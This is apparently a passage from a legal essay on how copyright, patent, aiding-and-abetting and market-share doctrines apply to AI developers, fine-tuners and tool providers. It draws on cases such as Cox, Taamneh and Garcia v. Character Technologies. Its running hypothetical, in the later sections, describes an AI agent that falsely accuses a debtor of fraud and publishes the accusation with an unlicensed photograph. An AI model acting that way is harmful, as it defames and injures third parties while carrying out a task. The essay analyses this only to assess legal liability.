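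Thomas answered that the 1998 Act only created defences, and that Congress had said a company's failure to qualify for one should not count against it. His answer shows that the Act did not itself make Cox liable, but it does not address Sotomayor's point that nobody will work to qualify for a defence against a claim that cannot succeed. Ochoa expects hosting companies to keep removing material anyway, because they can still face direct and vicarious claims, neither of which requires intent.

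The difference between the two opinions may matter more for AI companies than it did for Cox. Sotomayor cleared Cox because it could not tell who was infringing. A company that runs a model on its own servers can often see which account asked for an image and what the model produced, so it could not always rely on that defense, though it would not need to under the majority's rule.

### Suits against AI developers since Cox

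Several copyright owners have withdrawn claims that AI companies are liable for what users generate. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let newspapers pursue such a claim against OpenAI. According to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025), he relied on more than 100 pages of allegedly infringing outputs in the New York Times' complaint and on widely publicised infringement by users. After *Cox*, OpenAI asked for judgment on the claim, and the newspapers dropped it.

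Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reproduces the resulting order. Judge Stein permanently dismissed the newspapers' claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to users' infringement. He also refused to let the New York Times and the Daily News add new theories against Microsoft. Because the newspapers had already conceded, he did not have to decide how *Cox* applies to a chatbot.

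AI Musicpreneur reports that music publishers also dropped their contributory and vicarious claims in one suit against Anthropic, and a vicarious claim about lyrics in Claude's outputs in another. These withdrawals have a limited effect on the claimants' case, because their main complaint is that the developers themselves copied protected works to train the models. That claim does not depend on what any user did.

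Claims have done better where the developer promoted the infringing use. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued MiniMax, whose Hailuo service makes images and short videos from written prompts. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) describes advertisements that featured the studios' superheroes and paid partnerships with Instagram users. Offit Kurman adds that MiniMax allegedly sponsored tutorials on making videos such as "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park". On 22 May 2026 a California judge held that the targeted advertising was enough to plead inducement. If the studios prove their allegations, the case will be close to *Grokster*.

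Disney and Warner Bros. are also suing Midjourney, another image generator. In July 2026, Midjourney asked for judgment under *Cox*, arguing that the studios have not alleged the affirmative encouragement that inducement requires. According to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026), the studios respond that their complaints are full of evidence of intent and that the motion ignores their vicarious claim. The judge does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

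In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, authors alleged that NVIDIA helped customers infringe their copyrights by providing scripts, or small programs, that automatically downloaded a dataset called The Pile and prepared it for training. The Pile allegedly contained about 196,640 pirated books. NVIDIA (2026) argued that its software was a general-purpose platform for building AI, with many lawful uses. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) reports that the judge agreed to examine the scripts alone, which the authors had alleged did nothing except speed up infringement. In May 2026 he allowed the claim to continue on the theory that the scripts were tailored to infringement.

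He also allowed it on the theory of inducement, holding that a company can encourage infringement without advertising it, and that writing and distributing code to fetch the files could be enough. This part of the ruling is more debatable, because if supplying a useful tool counts as encouragement, a claimant could call supplying almost anything inducement and avoid the question of lawful uses. The ruling is easier to defend on its facts, because the scripts allegedly collected one particular set of files.

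The judge dismissed the vicarious claim but allowed the plaintiffs to try again. They had shown that NVIDIA controlled its own tools, not that it could stop customers from getting the books elsewhere.

### Ignored notices and wilful blindness

Six days after *Cox*, another California judge allowed a photographer's claim against Twitter, now X, to continue. The photographer said Twitter had done nothing about the more than 100 takedown notices he had sent. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) reports that the judge distinguished *Cox* in a footnote because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. It concludes that *Cox* does not protect wilful blindness to specific infringement.

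Wilful blindness has a narrower meaning in patent law, where the leading case is *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, copied a deep fryer made by SEB, a French rival. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, without telling the lawyer that it had copied SEB's. A party is liable for inducing patent infringement only if it knew that the induced acts infringed a patent, and Pentalpha said it had not known of SEB's patent.

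The Supreme Court held that wilful blindness can take the place of knowledge. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough. A fine-tuner that thinks its model probably infringes a patent and tells its engineers not to check would be wilfully blind, while one that knows patents are common in its field and never checks would be at most reckless.

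Twitter's alleged conduct fits this definition poorly. A company that receives 100 notices has been told about the infringement, so its fault lies in what it did afterwards. In any case, wilful blindness only substitutes for knowledge, and after *Cox* knowledge does not establish contributory infringement. The photographer's better argument is that ignoring every notice was a way of encouraging infringement, but that is hard to reconcile with the majority's statement that failing to prevent infringement is not enough.

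*eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim* (Goldman, 2026) describes a later ruling in the same federal district, in which a claim against eBay failed under *Cox* on a motion to dismiss. The case was easy because eBay had acted on the notices it received and the claimant had no lawyer.

### A patented method with no single infringer

A method patent covers a series of steps, and it is infringed only if someone performs all of them. The patent in *Akamai v. Limelight* covered a way of delivering web pages quickly by storing parts of them, such as images, on a network of servers. One step was to tag the parts that the network would deliver. Limelight ran such a network and performed most of the steps, but its customers tagged their own material. Akamai sued in 2006, and a jury awarded it more than $40 million.

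The parties disputed whether the law could treat the customers' tagging as Limelight's own act. Under the rule at the time, it could do so only if Limelight directed or controlled the customers, for example as their employer. In 2012 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, tried to avoid this question by holding, six votes to five, that Limelight could be liable for inducing infringement as long as every step was performed, even if no one party was responsible for all of them.

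The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in 2014. Inducement requires direct infringement, and under the rule as it stood, no one had directly infringed. Akamai compared the case to several people who each put a harmless amount of waste into a stream and together pollute it. Tort law can hold them all liable. Justice Alito replied that the polluters had together invaded the victim's rights, but nobody had invaded Akamai's, because a patent gives no rights over anything less than the complete method.

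That reply is somewhat circular. Limelight and its customers had together performed every step, and Akamai's rights were intact only because the law did not count their steps together. Alito acknowledged that a company might escape liability by leaving one step to its customers. He blamed the Federal Circuit's narrow rule on direct infringement and left that court free to reconsider it.

In August 2015, the Federal Circuit held that one party is responsible for steps performed by others if it directs or controls them, or if they form a joint enterprise. Direction or control now includes making a benefit conditional on performing a step and setting how or when the step is performed. Limelight's standard contract required customers to tag their material to use its network, and Limelight gave them step-by-step instructions. The court therefore treated the tagging as Limelight's act and restored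 the jury's verdict.

Joint enterprise here is a civil term for a shared venture, unrelated to the criminal doctrine in *Jogee*. It requires an agreement, a common purpose, a shared financial interest in that purpose, and an equal say in how the venture is run.

Suppose that someone holds a valid patent on a four-step method of collecting debts:

1. Train a language model.
2. Retrain it on past collection messages.
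3. Connect it to a publishing service.
4. Instruct it to pursue a named debtor.

In the four-party example, the developer performs the first step of the patented method, the fine-tuner the second, the tool provider the third and the user the fourth. Together they complete the method, but whether anyone has infringed the patent depends on how the parties are related.

| Who performs the steps | Direct infringer |
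|---|---|
| One company performs all four | That company |
| Four independent parties perform one each | Nobody |
| The tool provider performs steps 1 to 3 and lets customers use its service only if they perform step 4 as instructed | The tool provider |
| Four partners perform one each, with a common purpose, a shared financial interest and an equal say | All four |

When the parties are independent, the patent owner cannot establish liability by proving intent. Even if the developer knew about the patent and urged the others to complete the method, it would not be liable for inducement, because no one would have directly infringed the patent. In the other three arrangements, the direct infringer is liable even if it has never heard of the patent, because direct infringement does not require fault.

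Under the 2015 test, a more distant supplier can also be liable. In *Eli Lilly v. Teva* (2017), a patented cancer treatment required patients to take folic acid before their doctors gave them a drug. The Federal Circuit treated the patients' step as the doctors' act, because doctors made the treatment conditional on it and specified the dose. The doctors were therefore direct infringers, although neither they nor the patients had an unlawful purpose. Teva and other companies that planned to sell a generic version were liable for inducing the doctors' infringement, because their labelling told doctors to instruct patients to take folic acid.

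### The photograph in the four-party example

The agent's post included a photograph that the photographer had never licensed. The photographer's claim is in one respect easier than the debtor's, because direct copyright infringement requires neither knowledge nor intent. A user who had never seen the photograph could still be liable for copying it.

The photographer would have to show that the copying was the user's act. Since *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), many courts have required a direct infringer to have done something that caused the particular copy, beyond owning the system that made it. This usually protects a company whose servers automatically store whatever its customers upload. The user in the example asked the agent to recover a debt and did not choose or request a picture. A court would probably still treat the upload as the user's act, because the user started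 the agent and gave it the means to publish. But if the court decided otherwise and found no other direct infringer, every contributory claim would fail as well.

If the user is a direct infringer, *Cox* protects the other three on the original facts, because none of them encouraged anyone to copy photographs, and the model, the fine-tuned model and the publishing service all have substantial lawful uses. *Cox* would protect them even if all three knew that agents sometimes add pictures without permission.

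The *Akamai* test does not strictly apply to copyright, and the photographer seldom needs it, because uploading one photograph is a complete infringement. The test still helps in asking whose act the upload was. The four parties are not in a joint enterprise, since they have no common purpose and no say in one another's businesses. The tool provider did not direct the upload either. It set the format for posts, as Limelight set the procedure for tagging, but did not require a photograph.

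If the tool provider instead accepts only illustrated posts and tells agents to take the first suitable picture from a web search, it makes access to its service conditional on a step that will often infringe, and specifies how to perform that step. This resembles Limelight's control over its customers. The instruction would also be good evidence of inducement under *Cox*, because it is a specific act that encourages copying.

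The tool provider's position is less certain if the photographer complains and the provider leaves the post online. *Cox* suggests that inaction after a notice is not contributory infringement, but the ruling against Twitter suggests that some judges will allow the claim. The provider could also lose the safe harbour for hosting companies. The photographer might then claim that the provider is vicariously liable because it can remove the post. That claim would also require a direct financial interest in the infringement, and a flat subscription fee would probably not count as one.

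### When a fine-tuned model is tailored to infringement

A general-purpose model is not tailored to infringement under *Cox*. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) compares such AI tools to the video recorder in *Sony*, provided that the supplier does not market or design them for infringement or otherwise steer them towards it. Fine-tuning steers a model, so the comparison is weaker for a fine-tuner.

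Much depends on whether a court examines a whole model or only one part of it. Suppose a fine-tuner retrains an image model on thousands of pictures of one cartoon character until it draws the character almost perfectly. The complete model can still draw landscapes and office furniture, so it has substantial lawful uses. But fine-tuners often distribute only a small file of changes, called an adapter, that people add to a model they already have. The adapter's sole function is to produce the character. A court following *Nazemian* could examine the adapter separately, as the court in that case did with NVIDIA's scripts.

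It would be odd if the fine-tuner could escape liability by distributing the complete model instead. Courts could sensibly ask what the fine-tuner added in either case, and whether that addition has a substantial lawful use. However, a claimant could then divide almost any product into parts until one has no lawful use. Courts could limit this by considering only parts that the supplier built or offered for a distinct purpose.

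Even the adapter might have lawful uses. The studio that owns the character and its licensees could use it, and some parodies would be fair use. In *Sony*, the Court counted recording that copyright owners had permitted as a lawful use. As Ochoa points out, it also described the required lawful use in several ways, including "widely used for legitimate, unobjectionable purposes" and "capable of" substantial lawful use. An adapter that a studio could use, but that only infringers have downloaded, meets the second standard but not the first. *Cox* adopts the "capable of" wording, which favours the fine-tuner.

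Few fine-tuned models are therefore likely to count as tailored to infringement. A model trained to return the full text of particular novels on request would be a strong candidate. A model trained to imitate a photographer's style would be a weak one, because copyright does not protect style and many of the pictures would be lawful. The debt-collection model in the four-party example is weaker still, since persistence helps recover debts even when nothing is copied.

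A copyright owner will often find inducement easier to prove, because fine-tuners usually have to describe their models before anyone will download them. If a description promises pictures of a famous character without a licence fee, the owner can rely on that promise instead of showing that the model has no lawful use.

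## Aiding and abetting: Twitter v. Taamneh and Google's role in Garcia v. Character Technologies

Contributory infringement helps only people who own intellectual property, such as a copyright or a patent. The debtor in the four-party example, who lost $100,000 after a false accusation, would have to rely on general tort law, which makes a person liable for aiding and abetting someone else's wrong even if the two never agreed on anything.

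American courts have recently applied this rule to technology companies with opposite results. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Facebook, Google and Twitter had aided an attack by letting a terrorist organisation use their platforms. Two years later, a Florida judge let a claim proceed that Google had aided the maker of a companion chatbot. A 14-year-old boy had become attached to the chatbot and died by suicide.

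### Three forms of concerted action

Section 876 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which Illinois courts have quoted in full, lists three ways a person can be liable for harm that someone else's tort causes a third party.

- **(a) Common design.** The defendant commits a tort together with the other person or as part of a shared plan. Two drivers who race each other on a public road are both liable if one of them hits a pedestrian.
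- **(b) Knowing assistance.** The defendant knows that the other person is breaching a duty and gives substantial assistance or encouragement. Courts usually call this aiding and abetting. The Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (1998) quoted the section in a case about a drunk driver's passenger.
- **(c) Assistance in breach of one's own duty.** The defendant substantially helps the other person bring about a tortious result, and the defendant's own conduct also breaches a duty to the victim. An example is someone who carelessly lends a gun to a drunken friend, who then shoots a passer-by by accident.

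Liability under (b) requires knowledge of the other person's wrong, but liability under (c) does not. A victim who cannot prove what a supplier knew may therefore prefer (c), but must then show that the supplier was itself at fault.

### The burglar's bookkeeper

The leading case on knowing assistance is *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). On 5 December 1980, Bernard Welch killed Michael Halberstam while burgling Halberstam's home in Washington. Halberstam's estate sued Linda Hamilton, who had lived with Welch for five years. She was not at the house during the burglary, and nobody alleged that she knew about the killing.

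But Hamilton knew a good deal about how Welch made his money. He had no job, went out most evenings and came home with antiques and jewellery, and he had installed a furnace in their garage to melt precious metals into bars. Hamilton did the bookkeeping and had his customers make their cheques payable to her. She recorded payments from customers but none to suppliers.

Judge Wald, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the judgment against Hamilton for Halberstam's death. The court required three things for aiding and abetting:

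1. The person who received the help committed a wrong that caused an injury.
2. The helper was generally aware, at the time of helping, of having a role in something illegal or tortious.
3. The helper knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong.

To decide whether help was substantial, the court considered six factors: the kind of act, the amount of help, whether the helper was present, the helper's relationship with the wrongdoer, the helper's state of mind, and how long the help lasted.

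The court held Hamilton liable for the death, although she had helped only with burglary, because she knew that Welch was committing some kind of property crime and violence was a foreseeable risk of that. The civil rule is wider in this respect than English criminal law, where, since *R v Jogee*, foreseeing a killing is only evidence of an intention to help with it.

### The nightclub attack and the social media companies

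On 1 January 2017, Abdulkadir Masharipov killed 39 people and injured 69 in a shooting at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on behalf of ISIS. Relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a 2016 statute that lets victims claim three times their loss from anyone who aids an act of international terrorism by knowingly providing substantial assistance. Congress had named *Halberstam* in the statute as the framework for such claims.

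The family alleged that ISIS had used the platforms for years to recruit, raise money and spread propaganda. The companies' algorithms recommended ISIS videos to people who were likely to watch them. The family said the companies knew that ISIS was using their services but did too little to remove it.

The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). Justice Thomas accepted that the family had satisfied the first two *Halberstam* requirements, because ISIS had committed a wrong and the companies knew they played some part in its activities. The claim failed on the third requirement because, in his view, aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and the family had not alleged such participation in the Reina attack.

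Thomas reasoned that courts should weigh knowledge and assistance together, so that strong evidence of one can partly make up for weak evidence of the other. A locksmith who opens a stranger's safe for a burglar at midnight helps so directly that a court can readily infer a guilty state of mind. A telephone company whose network the burglar used to plan the crime provides only routine help, so a victim would need much stronger evidence that it meant to assist.

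The companies' help was closer to the telephone company's. Anyone could open an account, and the algorithms matched ISIS videos with likely viewers just as they did cooking videos. After setting up their platforms, the companies allegedly stood by and watched. Courts seldom impose liability for doing nothing unless the defendant had a duty to act, and the family had not identified a duty to remove customers who used the service for crime. Thomas added that even if such a duty existed, the companies' distant inaction would not have amounted to aiding and abetting this attack.

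The companies' link to the attack itself was also weak. The family did not allege that ISIS had planned the attack on any of the platforms, or even that Masharipov had used them. Their theory would have made the companies liable for every ISIS attack worldwide. Liability that broad would require help as systematic as Hamilton's. Welch relied on her to turn the proceeds of every burglary into usable money.

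The help does not always need a close connection to the harm. Thomas gave the example of someone who intentionally helps others break into a building at night. If the burglars light torches to see and accidentally start a fire, the helper may be liable for it. A supplier might also be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way, sold something especially dangerous to a known terrorist group, or chose to promote that group's content.

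One allegation, made only against Google, was that it had reviewed some ISIS videos on YouTube, approved them for advertising and shared the revenue with whoever had posted them. This sounds more like active help, but the family had not said how much money was involved. Thomas pointed out that Google might have approved a single video and paid out only $50.

Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* describes the Court as having "shaken off" the directions Congress tried to give by naming *Halberstam*. Thomas did treat the six factors as aids to judgment rather than a checklist, and he criticised the lower court for asking mainly how valuable the platforms were to ISIS. This criticism matters for upstream suppliers such as model developers, because their contribution is nearly always indispensable and a test based on its value would count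 heavily against every developer.

Justice Jackson joined the opinion but considered it narrow, because it addressed only the allegations in particular complaints. She warned that the principles Thomas had drawn from the common law might not apply in other contexts. But the Court has since taken a similar view of suppliers, including in *Cox v. Sony*.

### Gun manufacturers and their dealers

ISIS supporters held accounts directly with the Taamneh defendants, whereas the defendants in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) were separated from the wrongdoers by independent businesses. Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers over weapons that dealers had sold illegally to traffickers who supplied Mexican drug cartels. The federal Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act blocks most claims against gun makers for crimes others commit with their products. Mexico tried to use an exception by alleging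 that the manufacturers had aided and abetted the dealers' illegal sales.

The Supreme Court rejected Mexico's claim against gun manufacturers on 5 June 2025. All nine justices held that the complaint did not plausibly allege aiding and abetting, according to SCOTUSblog's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. The manufacturers sold mostly to distributors, who sold to dealers, and Mexico had not shown that the manufacturers singled out dishonest dealers for help. Howe (2025), in *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers*, quotes the criticism that Mexico had not identified the dealers who would have been the principals.

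Mexico also complained that the manufacturers could have imposed stricter rules on their dealers. *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) quotes Justice Kagan's answer that failing to make independent dealers obey the law does not turn a manufacturer into their accomplice.

The decision is encouraging for AI developers that distribute through other companies. A developer may know that some fine-tuners will adapt its model irresponsibly, but it is in much the same position as the gun makers unless it knows about a particular fine-tuner's wrongdoing or gives that fine-tuner special help.

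### What Google allegedly supplied to Character.AI

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the supplier, Google, had much closer ties to the company it had helped. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. The app lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, and Sewell mostly talked to ones based on *Game of Thrones*. According to the complaint, he became dependent on the app within months, withdrew from his family, gave up basketball, and believed he had fallen in love with one of the characters. He died in February 2024. His mother sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google that October.

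The founders had worked at Google, where they developed a conversational language model called LaMDA. They wanted to release it publicly in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a model's words. The complaint alleges that the founders began working on their own company while still at Google, and that the model behind Character.AI "was invented and initially built at Google".

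In May 2023 Google also agreed to provide Character Technologies with cloud services, including the specialised chips that ran its model, and received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a licence to the company's model and brought the founders back to Google. That deal may be evidence of how close the companies were, but it cannot have contributed to Sewell's death, which happened about five months earlier.

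Google disputed this account. In a statement printed in ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*, it called the companies "entirely separate" and denied creating, designing or managing the app "or any component part of it".

### Liability as the maker of a component

Garcia's lawyers gave two reasons why Google should be liable for an app it did not run. One was that Google had made a component of the app. Under Florida law, the maker of a component can be liable for harm caused by the finished product if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. The maker can also be liable if it took a substantial part in integrating a sound component into the product's design, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

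Suppose a company sells electric motors to a treadmill manufacturer. If a motor catches fire because of bad wiring, the motor company can be liable for the burns. If the motor works perfectly but is too powerful for a treadmill, the treadmill manufacturer is normally liable. The motor company shares that liability if its engineers took a substantial part in designing the motor into the treadmill. This is strict liability, so it doesn't matter what the motor company knew or how careful it was.

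In an order filed on 21 May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed the claim that Google was liable as a component supplier to continue. She rejected a weaker version of the claim, under which Google would be a component supplier merely because Character Technologies had used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. She compared this with a case in which brand-name drug companies did not become component suppliers when a generic drug maker copied their labels. On this reasoning, publishing a research paper that others build on does not make a company liable for what they build.

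But Garcia also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that Character Technologies built the app on Google's architecture. Conway treated the alleged cloud services as evidence that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models. Garcia alleged that the defect was the model's human-like manner, which led Sewell to attach too much meaning to what it wrote.

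This reasoning is weakest where it relies on computing power. Google's chips may have been necessary to run the chatbot, but they did not make it imitate a person. Conway herself cited a 2006 case in which a company that designed car seats with the car maker had not substantially participated in integrating them. That looks like more involvement in a product's design than renting processors to its manufacturer. The claim is stronger if Google contributed the underlying model, which is the allegation Google most firmly denied.

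### The ruling on aiding and abetting

The other reason was that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies in distributing a defective product. Florida law requires the defendant to have actually known of the wrong, so showing that it should have known or ignored warning signs is not enough. Banks have often escaped liability for customers' frauds on this basis, even after overlooking strange transactions.

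Conway thought Garcia had alleged more than that Google ignored warning signs. Garcia alleged that Google employees had researched the dangers of the company's conversational models and that internal reports had described defects in LaMDA. Conway reasoned that if Character Technologies had built its app on LaMDA, a court could plausibly infer that Google knew the app was defective too. She compared this with a case in which a bank's investigator had looked into a fraudster's accounts and quickly found unusual activity.

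Google objected that strict product liability requires no knowledge, so nobody could knowingly aid it. Conway answered that a company can still know that another company is distributing a defective product, even if the victim does not have to prove that the distributor knew.

The judge in *Garcia* also held that Google's alleged help to Character Technologies was substantial. In *Taamneh*, ISIS had used the same services as everyone else, whereas Google's cloud services were available only to highly sophisticated customers, and Google had allegedly adapted them to Character Technologies' needs. The plaintiff, Garcia, had stressed how much help Google gave, how long it lasted and how close the companies were.

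The inference about Google's knowledge is open to doubt. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the judge could not yet consider evidence of what the companies had done since 2021 to fix the problem. If Google believed the problem had been fixed, it did not know that the app was defective. The post suggests that such evidence could have changed the result at summary judgment, when a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

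Conway also relied on the allegation that Character.AI "wouldn't be a product" without Google's chips. This reasoning measures Google's help by its value to Character.AI, which is close to the approach Thomas criticised in *Taamneh*. The evidence that Google adapted its services to this customer is a better reason to treat the two cases differently.

### Which claims survived and how the case ended

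Conway dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts usually require offensive physical contact for such a claim, and the conduct was directed at Sewell rather than at his mother, Garcia, who was not present. Garcia had separately agreed to drop Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the case.

All the other claims survived:

- Product liability, including failure to warn, but only for defects in the app and not for the ideas or expressions in its conversations. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms.
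- Negligence, and negligence per se, which means breaching a statute that protects people like the victim. The statute here prohibits simulating sexual activity online for a child to see.
- Wrongful death.
- Deceptive and unfair trade practices.
- Unjust enrichment. Against Google, this survived only because Garcia alleged that it had obtained access to users' data, including Sewell's.

The founders also argued that a Florida court had no power over them personally. Conway rejected that argument but allowed them to raise it again after 90 days. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment.

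None of this established that Google had done anything wrong, because Conway, like the judges in the Atlantic City hotel case, had to take the complaint's factual claims as true. A jury might have found that Google did not contribute a model.

No jury considered the question, because the parties settled. A court filing of 7 January 2026 recorded an agreement with Character.AI, its founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Fortune (2026) describes the settlements as agreements in principle, with undisclosed terms and no admission of liability in the filings. The court then dismissed Garcia's case. The parties had 90 days to finalise the settlement or, for good cause, reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). No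 appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and other judges are free to reject it.

### Why Google stayed in the case when Twitter did not

The table compares the three defendants on *Halberstam*'s six factors. The facts about Twitter and Google are allegations.

| Factor | Hamilton | Twitter | Google in *Garcia* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act assisted | Burglary | Terrorist attack | Distributing a defective chatbot |
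| Amount of help | Kept accounts and took customers' payments | The same service as everyone else | Technology and tailored computing |
| Present at the time | No | No | No |
| Relationship | Live-in partner | Arm's length | Founders' former employer, supplier and investor |
| State of mind | Knew of property crime | Knew ISIS used the platform | Knew of dangers in LaMDA |
| Duration | Five years | Several years | About nine months of cloud services before the death |

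Specific knowledge explains less of the difference between the two cases than it seems to. Twitter knew that a terrorist organisation was using its service, and what that organisation did was widely known. Google allegedly knew that a model it had declined to release in 2021 might mislead people about whether anyone was behind its words. Google had apparently never heard of Sewell, and Twitter had apparently never heard of Masharipov.

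Google's knowledge was nevertheless closer to the alleged wrong than Twitter's, partly because the courts described that wrong differently. In Taamneh, it was the Reina attack, a single event on one night. Garcia alleged that Character Technologies did wrong by distributing a defective product, which it did every day to everyone who used the app, so anyone who knew of the defect knew of the alleged wrong. If Conway had instead asked whether Google knowingly helped to cause one boy's death, the claim would have looked much more like the one against Twitter.

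The closeness of Google's involvement is a better explanation. Google allegedly had a relationship with one company, whose founders it had employed and whose product depended on technology Google had developed, whereas Twitter treated ISIS like its hundreds of millions of other users. But without the allegations about that technology and the shared history, Garcia's complaint would describe a cloud company with a large customer. Many cloud companies adapt their services for large customers, and a judge who followed *Taamneh* closely might regard that as routine business.

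Both rulings came on motions to dismiss, so the stage of proceedings does not explain the difference. It does limit how much *Garcia* establishes. In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court accepted the family's account of the facts and still ruled for Twitter. In *Garcia*, Google had only lost its motion to dismiss, before anyone had examined the evidence.

Google also faced claims under the component-part doctrine, which does not require knowledge, so it would have remained in the case even if Conway had found that it knew nothing. By contrast, a test of actual knowledge can penalise research into risks. Garcia used the work of Google's own safety researchers to argue that Google knew about the danger. A company that had never studied its model would have been harder to sue for aiding and abetting, but no harder to sue under the component-part doctrine.

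### Warning the developer and the tool provider

To apply these legal tests to the four-party example, suppose that selling a model that often defames people is a tort by the fine-tuner. A month before the agent publishes its post, a researcher sends the developer and the tool provider test results for the fine-tuner's model. In a third of the tests, the model falsely accused a debtor of fraud and tried to publish the accusation. The researcher adds that the fine-tuner has seen the results and is still selling the model. The table shows whether either company would be liable for aiding and abetting the fine-tuner.

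| | Before the warning | Carries on as usual afterwards | Gives tailored help afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | No | Probably not | Plausibly |
| Tool provider | No | Uncertain | Plausibly |

Before the warning, neither company has the necessary knowledge. Both may know that language models sometimes make false statements about people, but that is at most a warning sign.

The developer's position changes little afterwards. Under *Halberstam*, the helper must be aware of its role when it gives the help, and the developer finished helping when the fine-tuner downloaded the weights, which it cannot take back. If the developer then sends engineers to improve the fine-tuner's model, it begins to resemble Google in *Garcia*. Releasing its next model to everyone would resemble Google's role much less.

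The tool provider can still withdraw its help. *Taamneh* suggests that the provider may continue to offer everyone the same service, even knowing that some customers misuse it. But the provider is closer to the harm than Twitter was, because the agent published the accusation through its service. A court might infer culpable assistance from that connection, particularly if the provider can tell which agents run the fine-tuned model and could easily block them. The case against the provider would be stronger if it raised the posting limits for the fine-tuner's customers after reading the test results.

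The tool provider could also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online services from claims over content that somebody else provided. This defence might defeat the debtor's claim before a court reached any of these questions, but the court would first have to decide whether an agent's post counts as somebody else's content.

If the debtor could not prove aiding and abetting, section 876(c) might offer another way to sue the tool provider, because it requires that the provider breached its own duty but not that it knew of the fine-tuner's breach. In *Garcia*, Conway held that a company owes a duty under Florida law if it creates a foreseeable risk of harm to others and is in a position to control that risk. She applied this to the defendants together and did not ask separately whether Google could control an app it did not run. The warning would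 make the risk foreseeable to both the developer and the tool provider, but only the tool provider could readily control it.

The warning would make no difference to component liability. The developer's original model stopped when it met resistance, so the component was not defective in the relevant way, and the developer took no part in making it persistent. The developer could be liable if it had helped the fine-tuner design that persistence. The tool provider may not have supplied a component of the fine-tuner's product, since the user connected the two.

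Even if the argument about components succeeded, the debtor might not recover the $100,000, because product liability normally covers injury to people and damage to property, and the debtor lost customers. The photographer's loss is also financial. The doctrine would matter more if an agent built on the same model gave dangerous medical advice or damaged a factory's machinery.

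## Market-share liability: Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories

To sue a fine-tuner, the victim normally has to show that this fine-tuner's model wrote the false accusation. That may be impossible if several companies offer nearly the same model and nobody recorded which one the agent used. American courts faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when women sued over a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy and could not tell which of about 200 companies had made it. The California Supreme Court responded in 1980 with market-share liability, under which each manufacturer pays in proportion to its sales.

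### Two careless hunters

The doctrine developed from *Summers v. Tice* (1948), a California Supreme Court case about a hunting accident. Charles Summers was hunting quail with Harold Tice and another man, Simonson. When a bird flew up between them, Tice and Simonson both fired in Summers's direction from 75 yards away, although they knew where he was. One pellet struck his eye and another his lip. The eye injury accounted for most of the damages, but nobody could establish which of the two guns had fired the pellet that caused it.

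A claimant normally has to prove that a particular defendant probably caused the injury. Summers could not, because the two men were equally likely to have fired the pellet. The court thought it unfair that two careless people might both escape liability for that reason, so it required each man to prove that he had not caused the injury, a rule lawyers call alternative liability. Neither man could prove this, so each was liable for the whole loss.

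### Why the hunters' rule failed for DES

From 1947 until 1971, American companies sold DES, a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriages. The Food and Drug Administration ended that use after studies linked DES to cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it. Judith Sindell alleged that the DES her mother took had given her a malignant bladder tumour and precancerous growths.

DES cancers take at least ten years to appear, and by then few families could find out which company had made the pills they bought. All the companies used the same formula, and pharmacists often supplied whichever brand they had in stock. Sindell sued eleven companies, and her appeal concerned five of them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court rejected three existing grounds for holding the companies liable.

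Alternative liability did not fit Sindell's case. Everyone who could have shot Summers was in court, but about 200 companies had made DES, so it was quite possible that none of the five defendants had made the pills Sindell's mother took.

Sindell also argued that the companies had acted in concert because they had relied on one another's tests and copied one another's marketing. The court regarded this as ordinary parallel conduct. Firms in most industries learn from their competitors, and if that counted as a common plan, almost any manufacturer would be liable for defective products made by anyone in its industry.

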